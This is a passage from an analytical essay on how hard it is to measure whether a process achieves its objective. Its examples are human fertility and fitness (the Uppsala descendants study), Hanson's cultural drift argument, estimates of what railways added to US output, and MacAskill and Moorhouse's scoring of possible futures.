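| Poor family | 75% survive, leaving 3 | 30% survive, leaving 2.4 |
| Rich family | 90% survive, leaving 3.6 | 75% survive, leaving 6 |

In a hypothetical population where every family has the number of births that suits it best, poor families have four, rich families have eight, and 75 per cent of children survive in both. A researcher who records only births and deaths may conclude that extra births don't reduce a child's chance of survival. But a poor family that had eight births would end up with fewer surviving children than if it had four. Biologists can separate the effect of brood size from that of the parents' resources in birds by assigning chicks to nests at random, but nobody can do the same with human babies.

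Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how dangerous large families are. Parents who lose a child often have another to replace it, so child deaths can cause high fertility as well as result from it.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder reviewed studies of farming populations from before the fall in birth rates. The studies found lower child survival in larger families, but only one found that the women with the most births had fewer surviving children than women with somewhat fewer births. In the rest, additional births added less and less to the number of surviving children but still increased it.

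Siblings can compete for inheritance as well as survival. In rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children where sons inherited land, but siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed it. Even where heirs compete like this, parents have more often favoured one heir than had fewer children, since a second son was a useful precaution in case the first died.

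### Do small families pay off later?

In modern rich countries nearly all children survive, so deaths among siblings can't explain why parents stop at one or two. The remaining possibility is that children from small families have more children themselves. The effect would have to be large. A couple who had four children, each of whom had two, would have eight grandchildren. If the couple had only two children, each would need to have four to match that.

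Hillard Kaplan and colleagues tested this possibility in 1995 using interviews with about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Their model predicted that the observed family sizes would produce the most grandchildren, but men who had more children had more grandchildren. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but the study did not find that they had enough extra children of their own to make up for the smaller family size. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) later concluded that modern conditions appear to lead people to have fewer children and more wealth than would maximise fitness.

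Counting descendants only as far as grandchildren could miss a benefit of small families, because wealth can pass down a family and its effects might appear only after several generations. Goodman and colleagues could test this because they had records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, with their parents and all their registered descendants up to 2009.

By 2009 some of these families included great-great-grandchildren, but the latest generations were incomplete, so a simple count would have favoured families that had children young. Goodman and her colleagues therefore estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given their age, sex, existing children and current Swedish birth and death rates. They multiplied each figure by the descendant's relatedness to the original person (½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and so on) and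 added up the results.

Suppose a woman born in 1920 has a daughter aged 60, two grandchildren who can each expect one more child, and a great-grandchild who can expect two. Her estimated fitness is

(½ × 0) + (¼ × 1) + (¼ × 1) + (⅛ × 2) = 0.75

The daughter adds nothing directly because she will have no more children. Her contribution is already present in the descendants she has.

If small families paid off in the long run, estimated fitness should have been highest for people with a moderate number of children. Instead it rose in nearly a straight line across the whole range, for people from richer and poorer homes alike. The number of children someone had was a good guide to their estimated fitness, with a correlation of 0.84, and the number of grandchildren was a better one, at 0.97. (The people without children strengthen these correlations, because they have no descendants on either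 measure. They do not explain why fitness kept rising with each additional child.)

Small families had other benefits. People from families with one or two children got school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher, and had family incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher, than people from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university, and the advantages were largest in families that were already well off. Some of these benefits lasted into later generations but faded. The size of the original family explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the people born in Uppsala, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

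The straight line gives a rough upper limit on a normalised score, with having no children as the baseline. If fitness rises in proportion to the number of children up to at least ten, someone with two has achieved at most a fifth of the attainable fitness. We can't give an exact score because the data do not show a number of children beyond which fitness falls.

This limit assumes that people with two children would have done as well with ten as the people who had ten. As with the rich and poor families, people who have many children may be healthier or have more help, and comparing homes of similar status only partly corrects for this. The study also covers only one region of a country with a generous welfare state, where an extra child may disadvantage its siblings less than it would elsewhere. These problems make it uncertain how far two children is from the best number, but they would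 have to be very serious for two to be the best.

The study counted only direct descendants, while inclusive fitness also counts help given to relatives. A childless aunt could make up for a missing child by helping her siblings have two more than they otherwise would, since a niece or nephew is half as closely related to her as her own child. This may happen in some families, but it poorly explains small families across a whole population, because the extra nieces and nephews would also be counted in the birth rate.

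If small families do not maximise fitness, there must be another reason why parents choose them. Kaplan proposes that selection gave people a desire for wealth and status and a tendency to invest in their children, because both once led to more surviving descendants. In an economy that rewards long education, parents can keep investing in each child almost without limit, but this no longer produces more descendants. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder find this plausible but warn against concentrating on what parents want for their children. People may postpone having children mainly to advance their own careers or to find a better partner, which would also explain why many end up with none.

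### Are people fitness maximisers?

In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining used birth data to challenge the idea that people behave in ways that maximise fitness. He observed that high-status families in modern societies did not use their greater resources to have more children (Liu and Lummaa, 2013). Vining called this the "central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", and according to Colleran's *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography* (2024), much of the field has since tried to explain it.

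Later data weaken the observation but don't remove the problem. In the Uppsala study, people from high-status homes had more children than those from low-status homes, mainly because fewer of the men were childless. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers and found that those with the lowest test scores had 0.58 fewer children than men with average scores, while those with the highest had 0.14 more. So status and ability can go with slightly larger families even in a modern society. But these comparisons don't measure how close anyone comes to the number of children that would leave the most descendants. A rich man with 2.2 children and a poor man with 1.8 are both far below it.

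AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues more directly that people are not literally optimising for inclusive fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things they value. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with cold calculation that served your fitness better, and whether you would agree to be killed if your replacement would spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept both offers, but Soares expects most people to refuse.

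An essay that its author has since retitled *Deprecated* replied that some people do pursue fitness, choosing partners and careers with future children in mind. It argued that people can be optimisers without feeling like optimisers. It also suggested that people refuse Soares's first offer because they distrust brain surgery, and that many would accept a pill that made healthy food taste delicious.

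One reader said he would take the pill, but to lose weight and feel better. Having more children had not crossed his mind. His choice is equally consistent with pursuing reproductive fitness or comfort, so we can't tell from it which is his goal. To separate the two, we need a case in which having more descendants would make him less comfortable.

The same reader said that a man who really maximised fitness would donate sperm as often as possible, under false names if necessary, starting as soon as he learned he could. The author mentioned fertility doctors who had secretly used their own sperm. A third participant replied that even they fell short, because none of the doctors he had read about had spent any money on having more children, although they could have paid for a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Lack of skill does not explain this, since they would only have had to write a cheque.

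The author withdrew the claim and said the disagreement came partly from the word "optimiser". A student who studies all week but keeps one evening free for a partner is still optimising for grades in everyday speech, but not in the strict sense, because she gives up some marks for something else. "Maximiser" has at least four meanings in this dispute, and each needs different evidence.

| What "maximiser" could mean | What would test it | What the evidence suggests |
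|---|---|---|
| Someone who leaves as many descendants as any available choice would | Numbers of descendants for different family sizes | Most people in the Uppsala study probably fell far short |
| Someone who always chooses what they expect to leave the most descendants | Choices in which descendants compete with something else | Almost nobody fits, since people pass up easy ways to have more |
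| Someone who gives some weight to having descendants | Whether they make sacrifices to have them | Many people fit |
| Someone whose desires would have led to the most descendants in the past | Family sizes under past conditions | Uncertain, since the !Kung result is in dispute |

Birth data are most directly relevant to the first meaning. They aren't enough to settle the second, because a low birth rate could also come from infertility, poverty or mistaken beliefs about what benefits children. Contraceptive use is better evidence about the second, since people who use contraception usually know it will prevent births.

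The third meaning is so weak that few people would dispute it, but it leaves open what parents care about. Someone who wants children to love and raise may be just as happy to adopt, but someone who wants genetic descendants would not. A mother in the discussion said that during her first pregnancy she had begun to feel like part of a line of descent rather than a separate person. A reader replied that a fitness maximiser would already have felt this way about her cousins, in proportion to how closely they were related. A feeling that begins with pregnancy looks more like a mother's attachment to her own child, which selection may have favoured without making fitness her aim.

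*Deprecated* also predicted that people who pursue fitness will become the majority, because they have the most children. This prediction could be true even if nobody today is strictly a maximiser, but it requires children to inherit or learn their parents' wish for a large family. In the Uppsala study, people whose parents had seven or more children had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than those from families of one or two, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Higher mortality in the large families hid part of the effect, and the difference in grandchildren was clearer, at 0.11 standard deviations. If these figures are typical, large families would become more common only slowly, and a fondness for children might spread rather than a concern for fitness.

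## Why claims about whole societies and eras are harder to measure

In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, the economist Robin Hanson cites falling fertility as the clearest example of a maladaptive trend and concludes that culture itself is broken. Others say that railways made America rich, or that humanity is likely to end up with only a small part of the future it could have had. These are also claims about how well a process did, but they are much harder to check than a claim about a courier's route.

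Five conditions make a claim of this kind measurable.

| Condition | A case that meets it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on the objective and can count it | Minutes per delivery | Two observers rank the same outcomes differently |
| The claim covers a definite population and period | People born at one Swedish hospital between 1915 and 1929 | The answer changes with who is included |
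| There are many comparable cases | Lenski's 12 flasks of bacteria | Luck can look like a tendency |
| We can estimate a baseline | Sentences with their words shuffled | Nobody can tell what the process contributed |
| Someone has observed or bounded the optimum | The fastest of eight routes | The shortfall has no known size |

A claim can fail one condition and still be informative, as with Lenski's bacteria, whose optimum nobody knows. But claims about whole societies usually fail several conditions.

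### Cultural drift

In *My Culture Posts*, an index of his essays on culture, Hanson tells readers to start with *Beware Cultural Drift*, from April 2024. He also presented his argument that year at Manifest, a forecasting conference, and *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* reconstructs the talk premise by premise. Hanson starts from the view that competition between species does more to produce adaptation than competition within them, and that the same is true of cultures. He then argues as follows:

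- There are far fewer rival cultures. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and elites around the world now largely share a single culture.
- Selection between cultures is weaker, because famine and war are rarer and cultures hardly ever die out.
- Conditions and norms change faster. The world economy has been doubling in less than 20 years, and activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.
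- Norms therefore go wrong faster than selection can correct them.

Hanson calls this process cultural drift, by which he means any change that selection does not cause. Newberry and colleagues used "drift" for random copying, which let them calculate how much a word's frequency would change by chance. Hanson has no comparable model of how norms would change with or without selection.

The first premise requires a count of cultures. Biologists can often separate two species by checking whether they interbreed, but ideas pass easily between cultures, so the count depends on where we draw the boundaries. Two countries with similar universities but different marriage customs could count as one culture or two.

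The second premise is plausible if cultures compete mainly by outliving each other. But norms can also disappear because people change their minds. Slavery lost acceptance in most of the world without its supporters dying out. If people readily copy neighbours who are doing well, selection among norms could remain strong even with little war or famine. To find out, we would have to know how often people copy norms that help them and how often they copy ones that are merely fashionable.

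Hanson has tried to estimate how much cultural evolution has weakened. He asked five large language models how much faster culture would correct harmful norms if cultural evolution were as healthy as it was until a few centuries ago. The median answer was about 5.5 times faster, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. These answers are not measurements, because nobody has a record of past correction times that the models could have learned, and models trained on similar texts do not give independent estimates. One of Hanson's readers also objected that such models are most likely to produce made-up answers about original work like his.

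### What falling birth rates show about culture

Birth counts meet the first two conditions well, and together with the Uppsala study they are good evidence that people now leave fewer descendants than they could. The further claim that cultural evolution has weakened needs different evidence.

Hanson himself gives two explanations for the fall, which are weaker cultural evolution and habits that once led to more descendants but now misfire because conditions have changed. He lists nine possible misfirings. For example, contraception lets people follow the usual norms about pleasure and mating while having fewer children, pensions replace children as security in old age, and parents who live far from their relatives get less help.

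Both explanations could be true, but misfiring could lower fertility even if cultural evolution were as strong as ever. A healthy process that takes 50 years to correct a mistake would also leave fertility low for decades after contraception became common. The fall in fertility alone is therefore weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

How long fertility stays low is more informative. In many rich countries it has been below replacement for about half a century, which is some evidence of slow correction. But this assumes that a healthy culture would correct within 50 years, and new misfirings may have appeared during that time. Smartphones, for example, could help explain why fertility has not recovered, even though they cannot explain why it was low in 1980.

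It is also unclear which standard Hanson uses to judge a norm maladaptive. Suppose a culture has 100 members and its women have 1.4 children each. If all the children survive, the next generation will have about 70 members. If the culture also attracts 40 people from elsewhere, it will have 110. Its norms are then maladaptive if the standard is whether members replace themselves, but not if the standard is whether the norms spread.

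Hanson expects high-fertility minorities such as the Amish and Mennonites to become dominant within a few centuries. He says they double in number every 20 years. A group of 500,000 that kept up this rate would number 512 million after 200 years and 16 billion after 300. The projection assumes that nearly all the children stay in the group and that the group can keep living the same way when it is no longer a small minority in a rich society.

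*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* objects that if the projection is right, selection between cultures is working, because cultures with few children would shrink, others would replace them, and the species would survive. A reader of *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* makes the same point. Hanson worries specifically about several centuries of declining population with little innovation, and about a less liberal world. These would be serious losses, but they are losses by the standards of the shrinking culture. On this view, Hanson could simply say that liberal cultures have too few children to last, and that this would be bad.

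The simpler claim is easier to test, because it needs only birth rates and the share of children who stay in each group. But it leaves out the cause of low fertility, which matters for policy. Changing pensions might be enough if low fertility is a response to them. But if cultural evolution has broken down, many other norms are probably going wrong too, and higher birth rates would not fix them. To support that wider diagnosis, Hanson would need evidence about norms unrelated to having children.

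### America without railways

Economic historians have a much better-defined question about railways, which is how much they contributed to the national output of the United States in 1890. But nobody can observe the United States of 1890 without railways, so the baseline has to come from a model.

In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated the "social saving" of railways in the United States, which is the extra cost of moving goods by boat and wagon instead. Much of his total came from farmland that he assumed people would have abandoned because it was too far from water. *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024) reports his estimate as a loss of 2.7 per cent of national output.

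Fogel intended the social saving as an upper bound. Suppose farmers send 100 tonnes of grain by rail at $1 a tonne, and boats would charge $3. The social saving is $200, the extra cost of moving the same grain by boat. But at $3, farmers might send only 60 tonnes. They would pay $120 more for those, and lose little on many of the other 40, which were barely worth sending at $1. If the amount sent falls steadily as the price rises, the loss on those 40 averages $1 a tonne, so the true loss is $160.

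This reasoning assumes that the 40 tonnes were worth no more to society than the labour and materials used to produce them plus the cost of moving them. Suppose instead that each tonne was worth $3 more than that. The country would lose another $120 by not producing them, for a total of $280. The social saving would then be too low, even if the freight costs were measured perfectly.

### From freight costs to market access

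In *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck started with the railways' effect on each county. They built a database of railways and waterways, worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, and used the results to calculate each county's market access, which is high if the county can trade cheaply with many large markets. When a county's market access rose by 10 per cent, the value of its farmland rose by about 11 per cent.

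Donaldson and Hornbeck measured the benefit of American railways through land values because land can't move. If workers and capital can go wherever they earn most, competition for well-connected places raises the price of land there until most of the benefit goes to landowners. Their 2013 working paper estimated that removing all the railways in 1890 would have reduced the value of American farmland by 64 per cent, and the version published in 2016 revised this to 60 per cent. The working paper also estimated that new canals would have prevented only 13 per cent of the loss, and better country roads 20 per cent.

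The 60 per cent loss is not directly comparable with Fogel's 2.7 per cent, because it is a loss of wealth in one sector and his is a loss of yearly output. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, losing $4.8 billion of land value costs about $380 million a year, or 3.2 per cent of an economy of about $12 billion. Hornbeck and Rotemberg also report 3.2 per cent for the study.

Two different methods had now given about 3 per cent. But both relied on the assumption that businesses everywhere were already using the efficient amount of labour, materials and capital, so their agreement is no evidence that this assumption is right.

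### Dropping the assumption of efficient markets

Hornbeck and Rotemberg tested that assumption with census figures on manufacturing. On average, manufacturers in a county spent only 80 cents on labour, materials and capital for every dollar of revenue. If a business could double its output by doubling everything it used, another 80 cents of spending would have brought in another dollar. Something must have stopped it from expanding, such as difficulty borrowing or a wish to keep prices high.

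Railways gave such businesses more customers, so they expanded. Each extra dollar of revenue exceeded the cost of producing it by about 20 cents, even if production methods didn't improve. Between 1860 and 1880, an increase in market access one standard deviation larger than elsewhere raised a county's productivity by 20 per cent.

"Productivity" here means a county's revenue minus its costs, rather than its output per worker. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing* explains the difference with two employees. Amy produces more from each unit of input, but Sally contributes 60 units an afternoon after costs, six times as much as Amy. The railways mostly increased what counties contributed after costs, rather than how much they produced from each unit of input.

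The result depends on whether the census recorded all the costs. Hornbeck and Rotemberg had to estimate the cost of capital from mortgage interest rates, but capital was only about 4 per cent of costs. Doubling their estimate would reduce the 20 cents to about 17, but unrecorded labour costs could have a larger effect.

Companies may have built railways where they expected growth, which would make the railways look more useful than they were. Hornbeck and Rotemberg therefore checked that the effect remained after they controlled for railway construction within each county. The remaining effect comes from changes elsewhere in the network, which a county's own prospects are less likely to explain.

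Comparing counties still can't give a national total. If a factory moves from a river town to a railway town, the second town gains and the first loses, but the country may gain nothing. According to a summary of the project by the NBER, an American economic research organisation, the county results have to be put into a model of the whole economy that also specifies what would have happened to the population.

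| Estimate | Assumptions about 1890 without railways | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fogel | Boats and wagons replace trains, people abandon remote farmland, and markets are efficient | 2.7% |
| Donaldson and Hornbeck | Trade takes the cheapest remaining routes, and farmland values reflect the loss | 3.2% |
| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | Businesses are too small to be efficient, and activity moves between counties | 5.5% |
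| Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | As above, but fewer people live in the United States | 27% |

The 5.5 per cent does not include the direct cost of using worse transport. Adding Fogel's estimate of that cost, 2.7 per cent, gives 8.2 per cent, about three times his figure.

In the last row, the population falls until workers are as well off as they were with the railways. The reasoning is that many Americans were immigrants, who would have stayed away if life in America had been worse. Neither version is very realistic, because some immigrants would probably have come anyway and others would not, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg also calculate cases in between.

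Other versions of their study give similar figures for the last row. The Becker Friedman Institute version gives 25 per cent, and the NBER version and Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* both give 28. Revising the data and methods moved the estimate by a few points, whereas changing the assumption about population moved it from 5.5 to 27, so a margin of error calculated within any one model would have missed most of the uncertainty.

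The larger figure also depends on counting only output in the United States. Immigrants who stayed in Europe would have worked there, so Europe would have produced some of the output that America lost. Historians can ignore this when estimating how much the railways added to American output, but not when estimating how much they added to the world's.

### Shares of the best possible future

In the series *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) puts whole futures on a single scale, which he and Fin Moorhouse define in one of the essays. Human extinction scores 0 if nothing of moral value replaces us, and the best feasible future scores 1. A future that scores at least 0.5 counts as "mostly great", and one that scores at least 0.9 counts as "near-best".

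Futures are given a normalised score, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. Any other future is scored by comparing it with a gamble between those two. A future exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction scores 0.3, and one worse than extinction scores below zero.

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine ranking all the ways that things could go, and their optimum is the one at the 99.99th percentile rather than the best future anyone can describe. The percentile is based on the probabilities of an observer who is much better informed than we are but can't predict chance events. They don't use our own probabilities because the top of the scale would then move whenever we changed our minds or found a way to improve every future. The definition is coherent, but nobody has the observer's probabilities, so we can't observe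 the optimum or put a bound on it.

They argue that even wonderful futures could score low, because a single flaw can spoil most of the value. For example, a society might be rich and free but mistreat vast numbers of digital minds. In their simplest model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48.

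The average future's score in this model depends heavily on how the scale is defined. If we take the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, the average future scores 0.065. At the 99.99th percentile, which their definition specifies, the best feasible future has a value of about 0.64 and the average one scores 0.049. If we average the five factors instead of multiplying them, the average future scores about 0.55 and counts as mostly great. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether flaws multiply in this way. The product model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since none of its factors can be negative.

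### One future, several scores

MacAskill and Moorhouse also show that the same future can score very differently under different moral views. They imagine a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion people at a time live happy, free lives, mostly in our solar system. If twice as many good lives are always twice as good, this utopia achieves almost none of the value possible. Even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would score about one 20-billionth, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. But if value has an upper limit that a single flourishing solar system nearly reaches, the same utopia might score 0.8.

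MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that most views with an upper limit are demanding too. On some of them, the limit applies to good and bad things separately. If a civilisation across 10²² stars put one part in 10²² of its resources to bad uses, it would contain a solar system's worth of bad things, which on these views is enough to lose more than half of the attainable value. They conclude that few plausible views make a great future easy to reach. Their argument depends on rejecting the more relaxed views because of what those views imply about cases such as a million galaxies of suffering. They admit that it is very hard to reason clearly about the value of the future.

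Someone unsure which view is right might want to average the scores, which assumes that the distance from extinction to the best future matters equally on every view. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, the utopia scores 0.8 on two views and 0.0001 on a third, for an average of 0.53. They call the choice to treat these distances as equal entirely arbitrary, because each view determines only the relative sizes of its own gaps between futures.

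Fixing the best feasible future's score at 1 has odd consequences. In the 1920s astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a view that sets no upper limit on value, this made the best feasible future far better. Keeping that future's score at 1 would shrink the view's scores for everything else, so the discovery would make the view count for less in decisions about familiar things.

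The method used to match the three views can also reverse a decision. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safe option, with a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, with a risky one that has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 10 per cent chance of a terrible one. If the distance in value from extinction to the best future is set equal for all three views, the risky option looks worse than extinction. Another way of matching the views makes it look much better than the safe option.

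All these scores depend on the assumption that any two futures can be compared, which MacAskill and Moorhouse describe as very substantive. Someone might reasonably think that a small, ancient, peaceful civilisation and a vast, restless one are good in such different ways that gambles can't be used to determine which is better, and on that view at least one of the two has no score.

### Making a broad claim easier to test

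Broad claims can still be useful despite these difficulties. A government deciding whether to subsidise a railway has to assume something about its effects, and a stated estimate is easier to correct than an unstated one. The dispute over American railways made progress because Fogel stated his assumptions clearly enough for later researchers to replace them one at a time.

Sometimes a rough range is enough to support a conclusion. MacAskill compares the gain from preventing every catastrophe that would leave the future with almost no value with the gain from making every surviving future as good as possible. If S is the chance of survival and F is the average score of a future in which we survive, the gains are

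gain from certain survival = (1 − S) × F

gain from the best feasible future = S × (1 − F)

With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, the gains are 0.02 and 0.72, so the second is 36 times the first. With S at 99 per cent and F at 1 per cent, the second is 9,801 times the first. The exact ratio is very uncertain, but the second gain is larger whenever S is greater than F, so we only need to know whether S or F is higher. The dispute about moral views still matters, because if S is 80 per cent and F is 90 per cent, the first gain is more than twice the second. MacAskill also accepts that improving the surviving futures may be harder, which he regards as the strongest argument against giving it priority.

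Breaking a claim into parts helps if we can check some of them separately. Cultural drift contains claims about how many cultures share a given norm, how quickly people abandon norms that harm them, and whether harmful norms last longer where cultures face less competition. A researcher could study each of these in a particular region and period. But dividing a claim does not by itself make it more precise. If a result is the product of five factors and we know only that each lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the result could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.59.

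A broad theory is also easier to test if it predicts differences between groups. Hanson and the economist Bill Dickens proposed that farming strengthened a tendency in women, as they became richer, to pursue status rather than raise children. A post at Econlib objected that men should then want more children than women, and that the gap should widen as people get richer. It reported that men and women around the world largely agree on how many children they want. If the theory implies such a gap, this is strong evidence against it. The worldwide fall in fertility could not have tested the theory in this way, because Hanson and Dickens designed the theory to explain that fall.

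The same approach could separate the effects of the nine misfirings. If pensions are an important cause, fertility should fall more among people who gain a pension than among similar people who don't. If distance from relatives is important, couples who move away from their parents should have fewer children than couples who stay, after allowing for the reasons people move.

### What a countable proxy leaves out

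Most of these tests replace the original objective with something easier to count, which can miss a large part of what people cared about. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimate that the $8 billion invested in American railways produced a social return of 48 per cent a year, of which the railway companies received only 7 per cent. Measuring the railways' contribution by the companies' profits would therefore have missed nearly all of it.

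Land values capture more of the benefit, but how much they capture depends on how markets work. Suppose a new railway lets a mill expand, and the expansion adds $100 a year more than it costs. If mills compete for the site, the landowner can raise the rent by nearly $100. If only one firm can get a loan to build a mill, the landowner might get $20 and the firm $80. The railway produces the same gain in both cases, but its effect on land values is nearly five times as large in the first.

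A proxy can rank railways wrongly because the share of the benefit it captures varies. A study based on land values would tend to undervalue railways in places where businesses faced little competition, which may be where railways did the most good.

Births are also a problematic proxy for a healthy culture because a culture can raise its birth rate in ways that few people would call an improvement. If a government banned contraception and kept girls out of school, births would probably rise. A scale that counts only births would not distinguish this from a rise caused by cheaper housing or more help for parents. Nor would it capture Hanson's worry about a less liberal world, since much of his fear is that illiberal groups will have more children.

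Measuring several proxies can show whether the choice of proxy matters. If they move together, any of them is probably good enough for the original claim. If they don't, the claim combined several objectives, and people who agree on every number may still disagree about how well things went. For example, Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate with a smaller population puts the national loss without railways at 27 per cent, but it assumes that workers would have been no worse off.
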